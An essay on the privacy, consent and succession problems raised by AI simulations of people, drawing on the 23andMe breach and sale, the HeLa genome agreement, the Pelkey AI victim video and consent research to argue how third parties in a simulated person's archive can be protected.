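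A court should give little weight to the simulation's own answers. Anna isn't testifying when the simulation talks, and nobody can cross-examine her about a memory she may never have had. In May 2025, an Arizona judge did watch an AI video of Christopher Pelkey, scripted by his sister, before sentencing the man who killed him in a road rage shooting. But the video was a victim impact statement, not evidence of guilt, so it didn't have to meet the same standard of reliability.

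A lawsuit can also keep a company from deleting data. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A hosting company could honestly promise to delete the sister's messages and then have to keep them for months because of an unrelated lawsuit, so the safest course is not to upload them.

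### The 23andMe breach

In 2023, hackers got into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, roughly 0.1 percent of its customers. They used passwords exposed in earlier breaches of other websites, which customers had reused at 23andMe. Each account showed its owner's genetic relatives through an optional feature called DNA Relatives. The hackers collected information from about 5.5 million DNA Relatives profiles and 1.4 million family tree profiles, an average of nearly 500 other people's profiles per stolen account.

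The profiles could include a person's name, birth year, location, ancestry and the percentage of DNA they shared with the account's owner. The hackers offered some of the data for sale, including lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish or Chinese ancestry. A customer with a strong, unique password could still have her data stolen because of a distant cousin's weak password.

In June 2025 the British data protection regulator fined 23andMe £2.31 million. It found that the company hadn't required a second proof of identity at login and had missed signs of the attack for months. Requiring that proof and monitoring for attacks are ordinary, inexpensive safeguards, and they could have protected relatives without the relatives having to do anything.

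The same attack on a company that hosts simulations could be worse. If 14,000 customers each had an archive covering 300 people, the thieves would get material about up to 4.2 million third parties, depending on how many friends the customers had in common. They would get private messages instead of percentages of shared DNA. The people in DNA Relatives had chosen to share their profiles with genetic matches, but most of Anna's contacts would have made no choice about being in her archive.

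Anna's password would protect her sister's diagnosis, so the company should require a second proof of identity from Anna and everyone else who can use the simulation. It should also detect when one account suddenly asks about dozens of people. Better still, Anna could build the index on her own computer and upload only the passages the simulation needs. A thief who stole the archive could search it for the diagnosis instead of having to draw it out of the simulation with questions.

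### When the company is sold

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its genetic database was one of its most valuable assets. The company had long warned customers in its privacy statement that a sale or bankruptcy could transfer their data to a new owner, who would have to follow the same statement. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that a general warning wasn't enough for something as sensitive as DNA and that the company needed each customer's express consent to the sale.

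The company disagreed, and pointed out that customers could delete their accounts. By then, about 1.9 million people, or 15 percent of customers, had requested deletion. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding with $305 million, after the drug company Regeneron had offered $256 million. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and continue to allow deletion. The judge approved the sale at the end of June without requiring everyone's consent, although several states still objected.

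Relatives who had never taken a test had no say in the sale. They had no account to delete and would have received no email about it, yet the new owner could learn as much about them as the old one could. Customers who deleted their data were still partly exposed through cousins who kept theirs in the database.

Databases have also moved to owners with different interests. Two hobbyists started GEDmatch, which now belongs to a forensic business. deCODE genetics, which once hoped to run Iceland's national health database, went bankrupt in 2009, and the drug company Amgen bought it in 2012.

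Companies that hold personal archives can have the same troubles. StoryFile, which made the clone that unsettled the reporter's family, filed for bankruptcy in 2024, owing about $4.5 million. It said it was setting up a system to let families keep their recordings if it closed. In December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, a startup that sold a wearable pendant for recording conversations. Limitless customers could export or delete their recordings, but the people they had recorded were not given that choice.

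American bankruptcy law partly protects personal information that customers provide when they buy a product. A court may have to appoint an independent privacy expert before a bankrupt company can sell this information in a way that breaks its own privacy policy. But this protection may not cover Anna's sister, because she isn't a customer and Anna supplied the messages. A company that bought the simulation could ask it about the sister's illness as easily as Anna's mother could, and might have more reason to if it sold advertising or insurance.

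Before uploading anything, Anna should check what the company's terms allow after a sale. A promise that the buyer will follow the current policy offers little protection if that policy lets the company change it at any time. The company should ask the sister for consent again before giving her messages to a new owner, and delete them if she doesn't reply, because she agreed to a particular arrangement with Anna, not to the buyer's plans. The terms should also forbid any owner from questioning a simulation for its own purposes.

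If the company closes, it should return the archive to Anna and delete everything it made from the archive, including any fine-tuned model. Families may need a few months to download what they want to keep, especially if the simulated person has died. Maryland's rule on certified notice would be useful because the company could send Anna written confirmation of the deletion, which she could pass on to her sister.

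## Who decides when the simulated person is dead and relatives disagree

While Anna is alive, her sister can complain to her about something the simulation said, and Anna can fix it the same evening. If Anna dies, nobody can ask her whether a story about her father is true, what she promised her sister, or whether she would still want the simulation to run. Most of the 300 people in the archive may outlive her, and those closest to her will be grieving. Her mother might want to talk to the simulation every night, while her sister can't bear the thought of it.

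Someone has to take over Anna's decisions, and few families have a rule for choosing that person. In one well-documented case from genetics, a dead woman's relatives gained a say over data about her.

### The HeLa agreement

In 2013, researchers posted the HeLa genome online. It came from cells that doctors had taken from Henrietta Lacks's tumor without her knowledge. Posting it broke no law, but her granddaughter Jeri Lacks-Whye compared it to putting her grandmother's medical records "out there for the world to see", according to Scientific American. The researchers took the data down within days, but a second team, funded by NIH, was about to publish another HeLa genome in a journal that required authors to release their data.

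Hudson and Collins (2013), in *Biospecimen policy*, describe how they negotiated a solution for NIH, which Collins directed at the time. Over four months they met members of the family three times, and some relatives also saw a genetic counselor to learn what the data might reveal about them. NIH could publish the genome openly, release it only to researchers who applied and accepted certain terms, or withhold it. The family members unanimously preferred the second option. Hudson and Collins say NIH would have had difficulty withholding the data, so the family had less choice than the three options suggest.

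EGA's *HeLa Cell Genome Sequencing Studies*, a catalog entry for the data, outlines the procedure for getting access. A working group that includes members of the Lacks family checks each request against the terms of use. The group reports to an advisory committee, which makes a recommendation to NIH's director. Successful applicants get access for a year.

Researchers may use the HeLa genome data only for biomedical research, which excludes studies of ancestry (Manson and Wolinetz, 2020, *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group*). They must disclose any commercial plans, acknowledge Lacks and her family in publications, and never contact the family. The working group can object to a study of Lacks's ancestry, but its published criteria don't let relatives reject a study just because they dislike it. The relatives also couldn't outvote the other members. *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group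 Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024) lists three relatives among eight members, not counting a secretary.

| Requests for the HeLa genome | By June 2020 | By December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the working group | 89 | 98 |
| Approved by the director | 82 | 91 |
| Refused by the director | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected by staff because applicants didn't answer questions | 5 | 5 |
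| Awaiting a decision | 1 | 1 |

The director refused only one request in eleven years. Requests have become rare, with nine in the last four and a half years of that period. Pacific Standard's *The Paradox of Science and Privacy* predicted that many scientists would test their ideas on a different genome to avoid the paperwork. The decline fits that prediction, though scientists may also have less need for the HeLa genome now.

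A committee that almost never refuses a request can still be useful to relatives. David Lacks Jr., a grandson of Henrietta Lacks who serves on one such committee, said the family wanted to know about research beforehand, not to stop it (NCI at Frederick's *NIH–Lacks Family Partnership Gives Henrietta Lacks' Descendants a Seat at the Table*). The seats give the family advance notice and a voice, but no veto.

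### Who spoke for the Lacks family

Hudson and Collins announced that two relatives would serve on the working group, but didn't explain how they would be chosen. A third relative joined later. Smithsonian Magazine's *New Claims Prove the Henrietta Lacks Controversy Is Far From Over* reports that Lacks's eldest son, Lawrence, has since called the agreement invalid and said he was cut out of the process. A son gets half his DNA from his mother, while a grandchild gets about a quarter from each grandmother. If seats went to the relatives whose DNA the genome reveals most, Lawrence would have had a stronger claim than the grandchildren who got them. The decision that Hudson and Collins describe as unanimous may have been unanimous only among the relatives who took part.

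The agreement also doesn't cover everyone. NIH's *Update to HeLa Cell Whole Genome Sequence Data Submission and Access* (2024) applies it to NIH-funded researchers who sequence HeLa cells and to anyone who wants the data from NIH's restricted databases. A laboratory without NIH funding could sequence the cells and publish the result. Anna's family would have the same problem if a cousin kept a copy of her archive and built a second simulation.

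Hudson and Collins said they weren't setting a precedent, because doctors had taken the cells without consent and millions of people knew the family's name. But the relatives got a say because the genome reveals things about them, much as the daughter in the Icelandic case had an interest of her own in her father's records. By the same reasoning, the people Anna's archive exposes, most of whom are friends and acquaintances, should have a say over her simulation. A committee of only her relatives would resemble the HeLa committee but leave out many of the people it should protect.

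### What the dead person wanted

Anna could prevent some disputes by recording her wishes. Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, tested how much such wishes matter to the public, in an experiment summarized in De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024). American adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash and whose friends consider using a company's service to simulate her. They first rated how socially acceptable this would be on a five-point scale, without knowing what she wanted. Then they were told, at random, either that she had agreed or that she had refused, and rated it again.

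People who learned that she had agreed gave ratings about two points higher on average. In that group, 58 percent found the simulation acceptable, compared with 3 percent of those who learned that she had refused. So a recorded refusal is nearly decisive for the public, but many people remain unconvinced even when the person consented.

Iwasaki also found that 11 percent of respondents considered the simulation acceptable when nobody knew the woman's wishes, and 27 percent did when her parents had agreed. The parents' permission added about 16 percentage points, roughly a third of the 47 points that her own consent added. This comparison is imprecise because it combines answers from different parts of the study.

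When people imagined themselves as the woman, 28 percent would have agreed to the simulation and 59 percent were against it. A company that simulated everyone who left no instructions would therefore go against the wishes of about twice as many people as would have agreed. Iwasaki tentatively concludes that the law should forbid simulating the dead unless they agreed in life. Igor Kiriluk was a transhumanist, so his friends had better grounds than most for guessing that he would have said yes, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of everyone else.

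The experiment can't show how people feel about the other people in an archive. The woman's friends wanted the simulation, and the questions didn't mention what anyone else had written to her.

Anna's instructions should cover whether the simulation may continue, who may use it, who decides when she can't, and when it should end. She should put them in a private letter, because a will usually becomes public after a court approves it. In the letter, she can tell her successor to keep her promises to her sister, and she doesn't need to describe the illness. But she can't use the letter to cancel those promises.

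### What the digital ghosts proposal leaves open

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* proposes that builders get the dead person's consent, use only material that people provided for the purpose, and not mine private archives. The simulation should serve private remembrance, make clear that it is artificial, and not invent new memories. Under the proposal, heirs or executors should be able to change, pause or permanently close it. Most sideloads would fail several of these conditions.

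The proposal also requires "the affirmative permission of every party implicated". If that includes everyone in the archive, Anna's simulation would need 300 people to agree, which is almost impossible. If it means only the dead person and the people who use the simulation, as the surrounding discussion suggests, Anna's sister gets no protection unless she wants to talk to the simulation. The narrower consent rule would avoid both problems.

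Giving control to heirs also assumes that they agree. The paper describes fans who made an AI avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang. His parents objected that it "exposed scars" and that nobody had asked them. Siding with grieving parents against strangers is much easier than choosing between Anna's mother and her sister.

### Next of kin, a vote or a committee

If Anna died without leaving instructions, a spouse or children, her parents would share her estate equally under the law of England and most American states. If control of the simulation followed the same rule, the father she hadn't spoken to in years would have as much authority as her mother. He could demand that the simulation stop describing her childhood, or have someone rewrite her notes so that it spoke of him affectionately. Inheritance rules identify a successor quickly, but they don't depend on how well the successor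 knew the dead person or whether the dead person trusted them.

Even a loving parent may share a simulation with a wider audience than anyone expected. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, first used a simulation of him privately to hear his voice again. In 2025 it appeared in a public interview as part of their campaign for gun control. A friend who was happy for the parents to hear his old messages might not have wanted a simulation to use them in public.

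A vote among close relatives would reduce the father's power, but the result would depend on who gets to vote. If Anna's parents, her sister and the sister's three grown children each had a vote, the sister's family would have four of the six. A vote is reasonable for questions that affect everyone equally, such as whether the simulation may join the family group chat. But the relatives can't vote on whether to reveal the sister's illness without first learning about it. And five relatives who want to hear about it shouldn't be able to outvote the one who is ill.

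A small committee could handle these disputes better. It might include a relative, a friend who appears in the archive and someone with no stake in the family's quarrels. Like the HeLa working group, it would apply written terms, such as who may use the simulation and which subjects are off limits. It couldn't review every question, since a popular simulation may have hundreds of conversations a month. Committee members also shouldn't be able to read the whole archive, because that would reduce the privacy of Anna's friends, which the committee is meant to protect.

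Most families won't want to run a committee for years. Anna could instead name one person she trusts and a replacement, and have them call in an outsider only when relatives disagree. Whoever decides should prefer steps the family can reverse. If Anna's sister finds the simulation unbearable, they can remove it from the group chat and stop it from contacting her, while their mother keeps private access. One angry relative shouldn't be enough to have the simulation permanently deleted, unless Anna asked for that, because her mother may regret losing it and nobody can ask Anna for another.

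### The Pelkey family's video

Relatives might also try to use a simulation to win an argument. Christopher Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, scripted the AI video of him that an Arizona judge watched before sentencing his killer, Gabriel Horcasitas. The case shows how persuasive a simulation can be, even when the relative who writes its words tries to be careful.

*‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that Wales said at a Harvard event in October 2026 that she had avoided anything she wasn't sure her brother would say. She wanted the longest possible sentence, but she didn't have the avatar ask for one. She also didn't have it forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist who spoke at the same event, warned that "nobody is ever completely predictable."

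The avatar said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives", and the judge praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" as genuine. He then imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, the maximum and a year and a half more than prosecutors had requested. Wales chose all of the avatar's words, but she couldn't control what the judge would conclude from them about her brother.

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the video wasn't reliable (CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). The judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*, 2026). The avatar began by saying it was recreated with AI, but it also called the video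 a true representation of Pelkey, and the judges held that no disclaimer could fix this. They accepted the real footage of him in the same video.

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* also objects that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and that no archive could include that experience.

Wales told 404 Media that she is prepared to read the same words aloud herself at the new hearing (Gault 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). This is a good solution for families too. Suppose Anna's mother and sister disagree about selling Anna's flat, and the simulation says Anna would have wanted to keep it. The sister can argue with their mother much more easily than with something that sounds like Anna. Their mother may also have influenced the answer through months of conversation without realizing it. Each of them should say in her own name what she thinks Anna wanted, and show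 the other any message that supports it. For the same reasons, nobody should ask the simulation whether Anna would want it to keep running.

### What a mother's permission covers

Kiriluk's mother gave permission for the simulation of her son, which draws on summaries of hundreds of his private chats. Even if everyone agrees that she is the right person to speak for him, it doesn't follow that she can permit the use of what his friends told him in confidence.

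An heir inherits only the rights the dead person had. Suppose a friend once wrote to Kiriluk about a breakdown and asked him to keep it quiet. Kiriluk would have betrayed the friend by letting strangers question a computer program about it. He had no right to do this while he was alive, so his mother could not inherit one from him.

The law on letters makes a similar distinction. In the English case *Pope v Curl* (1741), the court held that the recipient of a letter owns the paper but not the right to publish the words. A mother who inherits a drawer of letters can therefore keep them, but she needs the writers' permission to publish them. Copyright protects only the wording, so an AI-written summary of a chat might not infringe it. But the duty of confidence, which helped Loreena McKennitt against her former friend, protects the secret itself. In England it can also bind someone who receives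 information knowing that it is confidential.

*Who Owns the Dead?* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Salgado, 2026) proposes "bounded succession" as one of four principles for regulating simulations of the dead. An obvious boundary is that heirs shouldn't get control over other people's secrets. Lawmakers could set this boundary without settling whether the dead have privacy rights, because the secrets belong to friends who are still alive.

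The trust Kiriluk's friends placed in his judgment about what to repeat doesn't automatically extend to a simulation of him. He knew them and would have had to face them if he talked, whereas the simulation may reveal a secret to a stranger without recognizing it as one. His mother can't easily decide what the simulation should keep private, because she may not know what his friends told him or whom they wanted to keep it from, and she may be one of those people herself.

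A stronger objection to removing the chats is that Kiriluk kept no diary. His papers record his ideas, but the chats show how he joked, argued and comforted people, so without them his mother would lose much of the likeness. That is a good reason to ask his friends, many of whom probably move in the same circles as the builders, for consent, but it doesn't justify letting his mother consent for them. If a friend doesn't reply, the builders could still keep the ordinary conversation from that friend's chats.

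Somebody would first have to find what was said in confidence. At two minutes each, checking the project's 889 chat summaries would take about 30 hours. A team that built such an elaborate simulation could manage that, but whoever did the checking would learn the secrets. The builders could instead have a model flag sensitive chats, send each friend only the summaries of their own conversations, and let them decide what to remove.

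His mother can still offer her own memories and recordings, allow the use of his face and voice, and decide who may talk to the simulation. If her son left no instructions, she should also be able to refuse the simulation altogether. A friend can withdraw what he told her son in confidence, but he shouldn't be able to stop her from hearing an imitation of her son.

Likewise, if Anna's mother took over Anna's simulation, the sister could keep her own diagnosis out of it, even if their mother and Anna's letter both said to include it.

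If a friend has also died, the friend's heirs could, by the same reasoning, give permission to use what the friend confided. But the builders would have to tell the heirs the secret in order to ask, so it is better to leave it out.
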